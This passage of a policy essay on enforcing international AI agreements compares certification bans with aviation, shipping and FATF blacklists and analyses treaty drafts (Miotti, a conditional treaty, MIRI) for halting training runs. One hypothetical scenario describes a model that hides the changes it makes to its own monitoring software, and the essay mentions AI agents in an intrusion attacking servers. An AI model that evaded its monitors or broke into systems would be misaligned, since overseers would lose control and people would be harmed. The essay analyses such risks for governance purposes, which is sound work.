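Each member would ban imports through its own law. A government that punishes a rule-breaker usually loses some trade, so each prefers to leave the punishment to others. Trager and colleagues suggest making the bans a condition of certification after some lead time. A government that kept trading with an excluded country would then risk its own certificate. But the threat depends on a few large markets staying in. If the United States or the EU left, other members might follow, and those that remained might have to make the bans voluntary.

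Members could also withhold chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to countries that had not passed international inspection. Such an agreement would share a weakness that Ansari identifies in existing chip controls. Those controls depend on officials being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when a buyer diverts it through a third country and stop banned users from renting equivalent chips in the cloud, but the controls do not provide any of these abilities.

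Trager and colleagues do not explain how the IAIO would withdraw a certificate, how long customers would have to adapt, or how a country could earn its certificate back. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) examines ways to detect violations of an AI agreement but similarly leaves open what response would deter them. Existing systems for aviation, shipping and finance offer some answers.

### Aviation and shipping

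The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how governments oversee their airlines and publishes the results. It cannot ban an airline, so the pressure comes from national authorities. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has run its own assessments of foreign regulators since 1992. Under the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, countries that oversee their airlines in line with ICAO standards are in Category 1, and those that do not are in Category 2.

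In May 2021 the FAA downgraded Mexico to Category 2. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, and the FAA restricted their marketing agreements with American partners, according to Mexico Business News' *FAA to Support Countries Before Airspace Downgrades*. At first the downgrade seemed to do little harm. Airlines said they would operate as usual, and Mexico Business News' *Air Safety Rating Downgrade Less Damaging Than Expected* reported a smaller effect than the industry had predicted.

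The harm to Mexican airlines grew with time. Aviación al Día (2022) reported in August that they had lost $460 million. It cited a study in which American carriers had 71.5 percent of passenger traffic, down from a year earlier but above the level before the pandemic. The study attributed this to the pandemic as well as the downgrade. Skift (2023) reported that by June 2023 the Mexican airline Volaris still could not open several planned routes, while foreign competitors expanded. Mexico rewrote its aviation rules, went through a series of audits and regained Category 1 in September 2023, 28 months after losing it.

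The pressure eventually worked, but it penalized airlines for the failings of a government office and benefited airlines from the country doing the grading. An AI audit run by one leading country would create the same conflict of interest. The FAA has since made its procedure fairer by warning governments and working with them before it decides on a downgrade, though it restricts new services in the meantime.

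The FAA's downgrade of Russia in 2022 achieved much less. The United States had already closed its airspace to Russian aircraft because of the invasion of Ukraine, so the downgrade added almost no further restrictions. AVweb's *FAA Downgrades Russia Air Safety Rating* reports that the FAA gave no specific reasons beyond a failure to meet ICAO standards.

The United States has faced little of this pressure itself. After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a congressional inquiry found serious failures in the FAA's oversight of Boeing. Other governments grounded the aircraft but did not shut out American airlines. They were probably right to ban only the dangerous product, but Mexico did not receive the same treatment.

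Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft and navigation must explain much of this improvement, so the figures cannot show how much the audits contributed. Technical help also matters. After ICAO found a significant safety problem in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from countries including Georgia, Turkey and the United States trained local staff until the problem was resolved.

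The International Maritime Organization audits governments, while port officials can detain a ship or turn it away if its flag state, the country where the owner registered it, does not meet the standards. They may also inspect and delay ships that have called at a non-compliant country's ports. But a shipowner can switch to another flag without changing how the ship operates. An AI company could similarly open an office in a certified country and keep training its models elsewhere. The IAIO would therefore have to check where the training took place and who supervised it.

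### Financial blacklists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing for more than 200 jurisdictions. It evaluates their laws and how well those laws work, and publishes two lists of countries with serious weaknesses. Countries on the "grey list" have promised to fix these weaknesses by agreed dates, according to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026). The "blacklist" contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks governments to apply countermeasures to Iran and North Korea, but only to check business with Myanmar more strictly, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

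FATF also has a regular procedure for removing countries from the grey list. In June 2026 it removed Algeria and Namibia after successful inspection visits (FATF, 2026). In October it removed Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Monaco, and warned Vietnam about slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*). The IAIO could copy this procedure by agreeing on a written plan with the country, visiting to check that the problems are fixed, and restoring the certificate.

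Foreign banks often do less business with a grey-listed country because extra checks are expensive, although grey-listing does not oblige anyone to stop. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, studied 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017 and estimated that capital inflows fell by 7.6 percent of GDP. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, put the fall in banking and capital inflows at 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. They tried to isolate the effect of the formal listing from what banks had already done during the evaluation, so their smaller figure is not an estimate of the full cost. Some earlier studies found little or no effect.

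After a country left the list, only 40 to 70 percent of the lost inflows came back, probably because banks are slow to rebuild closed relationships. AI customers who had spent a year moving to another model might not return either. Governments would then have a strong reason to avoid losing a certificate but a weaker one to win it back.

FATF listings seem to get countries to change their laws. Trager and colleagues report that 76 percent of countries complied with FATF's standards in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. It is much harder to establish whether money laundering has fallen, and Lagarda and Verastegui did not try to measure it. They cite research arguing that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance. An AI regulator could appear to comply in the same way by requiring a licence for every large model but never refusing one.

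Lagarda and Verastegui found the losses concentrated in emerging and developing economies, though some of these economies avoided them. While the United Arab Emirates was on the grey list, it ranked second to the United States for new foreign investment projects, according to an opinion article in AGBI (2024). Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* counted only three places in the Global North on the two lists: Bulgaria, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands. Bulgaria and Monaco have since left.

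FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but never put the country on either list, because countries that cooperate closely with Russia blocked the attempt, according to OSW's *Russia added to the EU’s ‘blacklist’ of money-laundering jurisdictions* (2025). Ukrinform's *EU to blacklist Russia for money laundering* cites a Politico report that attributes the blocking to the BRICS group, which includes China, India and Brazil.

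The EU then acted alone in December 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/1675* (2025) objected that Russia's financial intelligence unit answered directly to the president, that company ownership had become harder to trace and that rules on crypto-assets were inadequate. The Commission had to create a new category for a country that FATF had suspended but not listed. European banks now have to check Russian business more closely, and OSW expected banks in China, India and the Emirates to cut back their Russian business to protect their own links with Europe. A large market can thus partly make up for a blocked listing, but an AI organisation that needed its members' consent could be as unable to act against China or the United States as FATF was to list Russia.

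### A model from a country that loses its certificate

Suppose Brazil and Uruguay both hold certificates in 2032. Auditors discover that Brazil's regulator has been licensing large training runs without reading the safety tests, and the IAIO withdraws Brazil's certificate. Hospitals, banks and manufacturers in Uruguay use Brazil's leading model. Uruguay must now ban that model or risk losing its own certificate, even though nobody has found a fault in the model.

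What the ban covers depends on its wording. Trager and colleagues suggest that importing countries require any AI "involved in product development" to come from a certified country. Read literally, this would bar a water pump whose designer had once asked the Brazilian model to check a formula. A customs officer could not detect this by inspecting the pump, and few manufacturers would have kept a record of it. A workable ban would cover only products that contain the Brazilian model or send requests to it.

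Uruguay would also need to know whether the ban covered models that Brazil had licensed before the audit. If Brazil's regulator was doing its job when it licensed them, Uruguay could keep accepting those models and refuse only newer ones, as Google did with existing website certificates from two issuers it no longer trusted. In this example, the auditors doubt the older licences too.

| Use in Uruguay | What has to stop | Reasonable deadline |
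|---|---|---|
| New contracts with the Brazilian provider | Signing them | Immediately |
| Office assistants that reach the model through its API | Requests to the provider | 3 months |
| Loan software built on an adapted copy of the model | Use of the copy, even on Uruguayan servers, and sales of the software to other certified countries | 6 months |
| Hospital software that reads scans | Requests to the model, once a replacement has passed clinical tests | 12 months, or longer if there is no safe replacement |
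| Pumps designed with the model's help | Nothing | None |

The deadlines are rough estimates. A programmer may be able to connect the hospital to another model in an afternoon, but doctors have to try it on old scans, compare its mistakes and run the two models side by side for some time. The provider must be allowed to send security fixes during that year. Uruguay's law should also let customers end long contracts without a penalty, so that hospitals don't have to pay for two models.

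Such a long transition is acceptable only because nobody has found a danger in the model. If tests showed that it misread scans, Uruguay should suspend it at once under an emergency power. Brazil would still be under pressure during the transition, because its provider would stop gaining new customers in certified countries from the first day. Members could also stop selling chips to Brazil that day, although the chips already there would keep working.

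### Would trade law allow the ban?

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules prohibit a member from treating one member's products worse than another's, or favouring its own products over similar imports. An exception allows measures necessary to protect life or health, as long as the member does not discriminate arbitrarily or use safety as a cover for protecting its own industry. The agreement on services has a similar exception, which would matter for hosted models. Trager and colleagues acknowledge some debate about whether WTO agreements apply to AI, but assume that they do.

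To decide whether a ban is necessary, WTO judges consider the importance of its aim, how much it contributes to that aim, how much trade it restricts and whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues expect that an effective ban based on international standards would qualify as necessary. The last condition may be harder to meet than they suggest, because Uruguay could instead test each Brazilian model and admit the safe ones. The IAIO could reply that tests miss some dangerous abilities and that only a competent regulator can supervise a model throughout its training. This argument is persuasive for a frontier model but not for a small translation program.

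The WTO has already ruled on a ban that depended on certifying countries. The United States refused shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In *United States – Shrimp* (1998), the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the aim but objected to how American officials had pursued it. They had required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as their own, and had turned away even shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if it came from an uncertified country. They had also given Caribbean countries three years to adapt but others, including the Asian countries that complained, only four months. Countries that were refused certification received no hearing, written reasons or appeal.

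The United States then accepted different programmes that were comparably effective, and it won a second case in 2001. The IAIO should accept different national laws that achieve the same level of safety, give every country the same deadlines, and give a country a hearing before withdrawing its certificate. It should also let a developer in an uncertified country apply separately if independent supervisors have monitored its training.

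Governments could also rely on the WTO's security exception, which allows a member to take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security in certain circumstances, such as war or another emergency in international relations. In a 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel held that it could check whether such an emergency existed, and a failed audit would be unlikely to qualify. But these limits are hard to enforce. After panels rejected the United States' security defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs in 2022, it appealed to the Appellate Body, which had stopped functioning in 2019, so the rulings never took effect. A powerful country can ignore the limits more safely than a weaker one, though it may face retaliation.

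### Two blocs and the countries between them

Trager and colleagues also consider starting with a club of friendly countries. A club could agree on rules sooner and share secrets more freely, but outsiders would have less reason to respect its standards. If the United States and China each led one, each club would require its members to ban products from countries it had not certified. That rule strengthens a single global system, but with two clubs it would split the market. Kenya, for example, could not belong to both, and it would lose access to the models developed in the club it did not join.

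The two clubs could avoid much of this damage by recognising each other's tests for a few dangers both fear, such as help with biological weapons. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper for the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace, recommends binding rules based on what a system can do, not who built it. The rules would cover only loss of control and the misuse of advanced AI for biological, cyber or military harm, and would apply to models with exceptional abilities that took 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ calculations to train, at least 100 times Trager's example. Countries would cooperate voluntarily on testing and incident reports, and keep their own rules on everything else.

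Countries without frontier models would have few developers to supervise under the IAIO, but they would still have to enforce the import bans. They would also have less influence. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving some seats on the IAIO's board for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology, while keeping a voice for the rest. The IAIO could monitor companies in countries without frontier models more cheaply than a national agency could, but that would do little for a country whose main problem is that it cannot afford AI.

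Stauffacher argues that most countries will reject binding rules unless they gain access to the technology in return. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised peaceful nuclear technology to countries that renounced nuclear weapons. Many people in the Global South think the nuclear powers never fully kept that promise, so Stauffacher wants access to AI to be "real, funded, and early". Wealthier countries and development banks would help others adapt open models to local languages and needs, share regional computing centres and pay for fully open models such as Switzerland's Apertus.

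This bargain would give more countries a reason to join, but Stauffacher says little about how anyone would punish a member that broke the rules. The most useful forms of access would also be the hardest to take back. Other members could stop funding an offender or bar it from a regional computing centre, but they could not recall an open model it had already downloaded.

### Letting users change suppliers

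Schoemaker wants to make cutoffs less harmful to users. If customers could move their data and software to another provider without rebuilding them, losing one model would be "an inconvenience". Companies profit from making it hard for customers to leave, so Schoemaker wants governments to require open standards and to refuse contracts without exit rights. A national AI champion would not solve the problem if its customers found it just as hard to leave. The danger is already present in Canada, where three American companies hold about 85 percent of the cloud market.

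Schoemaker sees a better approach in Africa, where projects such as Masakhane build open language tools that no foreign government can switch off. A UN programme is also setting up shared computing centres there. But many supposedly independent data centres in Africa rely on foreign money and chips, and owning a data centre does not give a country control of the models running in it.

Interoperability would make an import ban easier to justify, because Uruguay's hospitals could move to a certified supplier and most of the loss would fall on the Brazilian provider. It would make a ban on exports to Brazil harder to justify, because Brazilian customers could use the same open standards to replace an American model with a Chinese one. A government that wants to enforce AI rules would therefore do best if its own users could switch easily and the offending country had few alternatives. Few countries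 would agree to a treaty on those terms, since any of them might become the offender.

Common standards also cannot make two models behave alike, so the replacement may accept the hospital's requests but miss a tumour that the old model would have found.

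## Treaty drafts that would let an international body order a halt

Under the certification scheme that Trager and colleagues propose, a country could lose its foreign customers, but nobody could order a dangerous training run to stop. Other researchers have drafted treaties that would create that power or at least require governments to use their own. No government has signed any of them. These drafts mostly target training, which spares bystanders but makes the treaties less effective against a model that is already running.

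### National emergency plans

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an early full treaty text. Its members would ban AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ calculations and regulate those above 10²¹. Article IV would require each government to have a plan for quickly detecting dangerous training and halting it, if possible before the run crosses the limit. The plan could also cover finished models, for example by withdrawing API access. Governments would have to test their plans regularly.

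Such drills would be useful even without the ban. A rehearsal might have shortened OpenAI's nine-day search for its own models after the Hugging Face intrusion. Miotti also proposes a hotline between national leaders and a similar channel for developers to report dangers.

Each government would still decide on halts within its own borders. Other governments could report a suspected danger to the UN Security Council, negotiate with the government concerned, and work towards an international agency later. The treaty would take effect once two countries had ratified it. A member could leave six months after giving notice and stating its reasons.

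### A pause based on safety tests

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the existing proposals and recommends a "conditional" treaty, under which development continues unless tests show too much risk. The treaty would cover military as well as civilian models and would need the United States and China as members.

Government testing bodies, usually called AI safety institutes, would set a threshold of computing power and test every model above it at intervals during training, with deeper access than ordinary users have. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and risk management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, whether from loss of control, another malfunction or misuse, the member governments would have to make sure that development paused.

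Under the conditional treaty, governments would carry out the pause, but an official could not invoke it without a finding from the institutes. In June 2026, by contrast, the US Commerce Secretary restricted Anthropic's models without any published finding from the department's testers. The treaty would not prevent a government from using its domestic powers instead of the pause.

The proposal leaves open what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model is not too dangerous, which puts the burden on the developer, but governments must act only once the institutes determine that it is. A model could easily meet neither standard. Scholefield and colleagues cite the British institute's view that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Developers might never be able to resume if they had to prove safety, while training could finish before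 the institutes collected enough proof if they had to show danger.

One way to get clearer evidence is to decide what result would persuade a sceptical minister and design the test around it. Luca Righetti, a researcher whom Scholefield and colleagues discuss, gives the hypothetical example of a randomised trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a biological weapon. A model that answers biology questions well may still not help them in a laboratory. Such a trial would take time, so the treaty would also need to let the institutes order a short pause on weaker evidence.

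It is also unclear whose finding would count. An institute might get full access and the necessary security clearances only for models developed in its own country, so the others would have to accept its results. In early 2025 China had no official institute, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work. The proposal has no voting rule for institutes that disagree, no deadline for a pause, and no procedure for appealing or ending one.

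### Compute limits and monitored chips

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. MIRI warns of human extinction if companies build superintelligence, AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to control it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would prevent anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing models.

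| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² calculations | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | The government reports it in advance, inspectors for the United States and China both approve it in writing, and the developer uses only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medical technology |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

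Developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the ban's limit by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. Miotti would prohibit possessing or using such models. Scher and colleagues would let them keep running and restrict only large modifications, partly because anyone can already download many of them.

To enforce these limits, the coalition would need to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, members would have to place every group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in declared sites open to inspectors. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Members would update their registers every 90 days and announce any transfer two weeks ahead. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory.

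The figure of 16 is based on how long training takes. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² calculations and two years to perform 10²⁴, the banned level. A data centre with 100,000 of them could reach that level in under three hours, so inspectors have to be at the largest sites before a violation begins.

### Who could order the halt

The coalition would have a technical body, run by a Director-General, and an Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China. The technical body could pause a training run, or a class of them, if monitoring revealed "worrisome" capabilities or behaviour. It could also require members to switch off chips whose use it could not verify. Either Council member could veto the technical body's decisions.

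In an emergency, the Director-General could immediately change the training limits, the size at which a group of chips must be monitored, or the boundaries of banned research. Such a change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Oddly, a pause order against one company would not expire automatically, even though these worldwide changes would. It would last until the technical body considered the training safe.

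| | Miotti's draft | Conditional treaty | MIRI's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Each government | Safety institutes make the finding | The technical body, subject to a US or Chinese veto |
| Trigger | Dangerous development, or the spread of a dangerous model | An unacceptable risk | "Worrisome" behaviour, or chip use that nobody can verify |
| What stops | Training or API access | Development of the model | Training, or the chips themselves |
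| End of the halt | No rule | No rule | When the technical body is satisfied |
| Appeal by the company | None | None | None |
| Notice for leaving | 6 months | No rule | 12 months |

A company that thought the technical body had misread its model would have to persuade its government to complain, whereas a person on the UN's al-Qaeda sanctions list can petition an Ombudsperson directly. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, closely resembles MIRI's agreement and is only slightly more generous. Under this draft, a proposed training run would be approved by default if the international agency did not respond within 30 days. The agency could extend that period, and a member government could appeal against excessive delay, but not specifically against a pause.

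MIRI's agreement would strongly discourage countries from leaving. During the year of notice, a departing country would have to give up or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. If it later worked towards superintelligence, the remaining members could still act against it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms would be hard to enforce, citing North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite UN sanctions.

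### A country that refuses to pause

Suppose the agreement is in force in 2029, and a company in a member country has permission for a training run of 5 × 10²³ calculations, which takes almost six days on 1,000 H100s. The company starts the run at 9 a.m. on Monday 4 June. On Wednesday morning the technical body tests a saved copy of the unfinished model and finds that it hides changes it makes to the software that monitors it. The Director-General orders a pause.

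The technical body has no police, so C's government has to make the company obey. If it does, the chips stop within an hour or so and the inspectors on site confirm it. The company keeps its saved copy and can resume from there if the finding turns out to be wrong. It loses time and the rent on the chips, but the halt doesn't interrupt any hospital services.

Now suppose C's government thinks the test was faulty and lets the run continue. At 6 p.m. on Wednesday the United States files a formal complaint.

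| Time | Step in the dispute | Share of the run completed |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, 6 p.m. | The United States complains | 41% |
| Friday, 6 a.m. | C must have acknowledged the complaint | 66% |
| Sunday, about 5 a.m. | None | 100% |
| Monday, 6 p.m. | C must have explained itself | Finished the day before |

C could meet both deadlines and still finish its model. The United States would have to go to the Executive Council before C's five days were up. If China agreed that C had broken the agreement, the Council could demand C's chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes. Sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council should normally come first, but members may skip them when time is short.

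A member could also take Protective Actions without waiting for the Council, which reviews them only afterwards, if it had credible evidence that C was trying to build or deploy superintelligence in violation of the agreement. This is easier to argue because the agreement's definitions include a presumption that any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits is aimed at superintelligence. C's model is only half the size that the agreement bans outright, but C has arguably brought itself within the presumption by ignoring the pause. Any action must be necessary and proportionate, which should rule out an air strike, but the country considering the strike would make that judgement first.

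If China sided with C, it could veto the pause. The run would then be lawful again, and the United States would have to accept it or act without the agreement's support.

The drafters could fix much of this by adding a faster procedure for cases where a pause is refused. The procedure might require the Council to meet within six hours and independent testers to repeat the disputed test in the meantime. It could also require C to keep the run paused until the testers finished, because a delay of a day or two would set training back only slightly.

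### A model that has already finished training

The agreement has a larger gap for emergencies like the Hugging Face intrusion, in which the agents used models that OpenAI had already trained. The technical body could pause training, but the agreement does not treat breaking into another company's servers as a prohibited activity in itself. The technical body could have the chips switched off only if it could not verify that nobody was using them for prohibited work. Inspectors might therefore be satisfied with a well-monitored data centre even while an agent running there attacked a hospital.

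Scher and colleagues focus on training because it is easier to monitor. When they wrote, they thought that running existing models could do little to bring superintelligence closer. They also conceded that governments would need more invasive controls once a model could cause a catastrophe during inference. After another year of rapid progress, that concession matters more than their view of existing models. Miotti's older draft deals with this problem better, because national emergency plans could include withdrawing a model from its users.

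Switching off chips could also harm bystanders. If inspectors lost confidence in a data centre that served hospitals, the agreement would require its chips to be switched off, with no exemption for essential services. Moving those services to another monitored site first would be safer, unless the danger were immediate.

### Vetoes

Under MIRI's draft treaty, the Executive Council can approve a surprise inspection only by consensus, so China and the United States could each block one on their own territory. The host country must also approve the inspectors. Scher and colleagues model these "challenge inspections" on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote within 12 hours to stop it.

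The drafters answer that no agreement can work without the two leading AI powers, and that neither would join one that threatened its vital interests. Each country's intelligence services would keep watching the other, and the technical body would have to give both countries everything it learned. This is a fair account of how a treaty might get signed, but a veto would stop only the joint response. If American intelligence found a secret Chinese training run and China blocked the inspection, the remaining options would be sanctions, sabotage and force. Both countries would therefore benefit from inspections that the accused country cannot block, and the drafters would do better to copy the chemical weapons rule in full.

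The draft on the book's website has a 15-member council instead, with five seats for the permanent members of the Security Council and ten that rotate. A majority could approve an inspection, and no member would have a veto. Smaller countries would have real influence, but a coalition of countries with little AI industry could outvote both the United States and China, and it is hard to imagine either government accepting that.

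Under MIRI's version, countries outside the two-member Council would have little influence. They could propose amendments, but the Council could change the agreement for everyone by consensus.

### Can inspectors find the chips?

Large data centres are hard to hide because they need substations, cooling equipment and as much electricity as a small city. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect difficulty finding those with fewer than 100. They also estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so inspectors who relied on sales records alone would miss many of the chips that matter most.

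At declared sites, inspectors would have to distinguish permitted inference from banned training. One method is to allow only slow cables between chips, because large-scale training needs much faster connections than inference does. The chips can then answer users' questions but cannot easily train a large model together. Better methods built into the chips are still years away, so people would have to do much of the checking at first.

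Better algorithms are a more serious threat to the scheme. The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. After three years at that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ calculations to train would take one twenty-seventh as many. The 16 chips that anyone may keep outside the monitored sites could then train it in 27 days instead of two years. The coalition would have to keep lowering its limits and would eventually have to inspect ordinary computers.

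Scher and colleagues conclude that the agreement must also ban research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train. The ban follows from their aim, but it is the part that inspectors could verify least. A few researchers working at a whiteboard produce no heat signature to detect, and one new idea can matter more than a large number of chips. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, the law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) are more confident about a narrower task. They argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. Rules for known developers with large data centres are certainly easier to check than a worldwide ban on such research.

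### False alarms

A mistaken pause in training does little enough harm that the technical body should be free to order one on modest evidence. But the word "worrisome" is too vague. It could cover both a model that hides its actions from inspectors and one that is merely better at chemistry than they expected. The coalition could publish a list of test results that would normally justify a pause, and leave the Director-General some discretion for unforeseen dangers.

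A mistake would be far worse if it led to military action. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq, which followed its obstruction of weapons inspectors, as one precedent. They do not discuss the 2003 invasion, which the United States and its allies launched over weapons that turned out not to exist. Intelligence about a secret training run could be just as wrong, and there would be less time to check it.

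The agreement requires a country that takes Protective Actions to publish their purpose, their targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The Council then reviews whether the action was necessary. But the United States and China would be the only initial members, and either could block a finding against itself. Even a one-day review by outside experts before any use of force would be a much better safeguard.

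### Surveillance and repression

Governments would enforce the research ban by monitoring where people with the relevant skills live and work, interviewing them, and placing auditors in organisations that might be doing forbidden research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers. They cite the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which allowed the death penalty for some disclosures of nuclear secrets, as a possible model for severe penalties.

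An authoritarian government could easily use such a system against scientists it already disliked and claim to be complying with the agreement. In response, the drafters would protect whistleblowers with secure reporting channels and asylum for them and their families. They also want the ban to be as narrow as possible and would exempt research on uses such as drug discovery. These protections are sensible, but asylum helps only people who can leave the country. The agreement also provides no court or commissioner to hear researchers' complaints about the monitoring itself.

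The United States and China would also learn a great deal about everyone else's AI. Before a medium-sized training run, a developer anywhere in the coalition would have to give the technical body its code and supervised access to its data. Inspectors could not take data away, but the technical body would have to pass what it learned to Washington and Beijing unfiltered. Other countries would have good reason to insist on the draft on the book's website instead, under which the agency would share information about a declared run only if it found a violation.

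### The use of force

Unlike most arms-control treaties, the draft by Scher and colleagues deliberately mentions that a member might bomb a violator. They argue that governments frightened of superintelligence would use force anyway, and that an explicit clause deters cheating and lets the treaty limit that force. Members could not use a Protective Action to take territory or change a government, and would have to stop once the danger was gone.

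The legal basis for using force is doubtful. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". States disagree about whether they may strike before an attack, and even those that accept this usually require the attack to be imminent. It would be difficult to treat a training run that might produce a dangerous model in some months as an imminent attack. Members could perhaps agree in advance to accept force on their own territory, but they cannot consent for a country that never joined, and the Charter prevails over other treaties.

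Force would also be hardest to use against the countries whose AI poses the greatest danger. The United States and China have the most advanced AI, and both have nuclear weapons. Neither could bomb the other's data centres without risking nuclear war, so the threat of force would mainly constrain weaker countries.

Scher and colleagues mention gentler options that they left out of their draft. The two powers could install switches in each other's data centres to permanently disable the other's chips, or every new chip could need a licence that several countries had to renew. Both options would give each country dangerous power over the other's economy. But a coalition could restore an expired licence the same day if the alarm proved false, so a temporary cutoff is preferable to both a permanent switch and an air strike.

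### Governments and an international authority

Scher and colleagues acknowledged that there was no political will for their draft when they published it in November 2025. In May 2026, MIRI's *Summary* (2026) described the difficulty: nobody gains from building machines that go rogue, but AI has real benefits and states do not want to fall behind their rivals.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the dialogue's first meeting planned for Geneva in July 2026. Both deal only with civilian AI. The panel assesses research and governments use the dialogue to exchange views, so neither could order a company to stop anything. They might contribute most to a future halt power by producing agreement on which test results should cause alarm.

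In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States opposed any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. China had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation two months earlier, but as a forum for cooperation and sharing the technology, not as an agency that could halt a developer's work. The two governments disagreed about whether to create a new institution at all, and neither proposed one with the powers in MIRI's draft.

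The United States and China have agreed on one narrow limit. In 2024 their presidents affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The statement doesn't provide for inspectors or penalties, but Scher and colleagues propose building on it in stages. The two countries would first promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. Later they would set up a secure line between their senior AI and cybersecurity officials, exchange confidential annual reports on their most important systems, and announce large training runs beforehand.

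Events in 2026 gave other governments reasons to want such arrangements, but they mostly tried to protect their own access to American models. In September, Koh and Walton (2026) argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that technology executives' warnings demanded urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Koh was once the State Department's chief lawyer.

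A crisis protocol would be a realistic first step, because governments could agree on one without giving anybody the power to overrule them. Each country would name an official who can reach its main developers at any hour, and a second who can order them to stop. The protocol would list the evidence to send with a warning, such as the model's version and the records of what it did, and set a deadline for replying. Governments could rehearse it twice a year with an invented incident. If unidentified AI agents attacked a company, its government could ask all the other members the same day whether the agents belonged to one of their developers.
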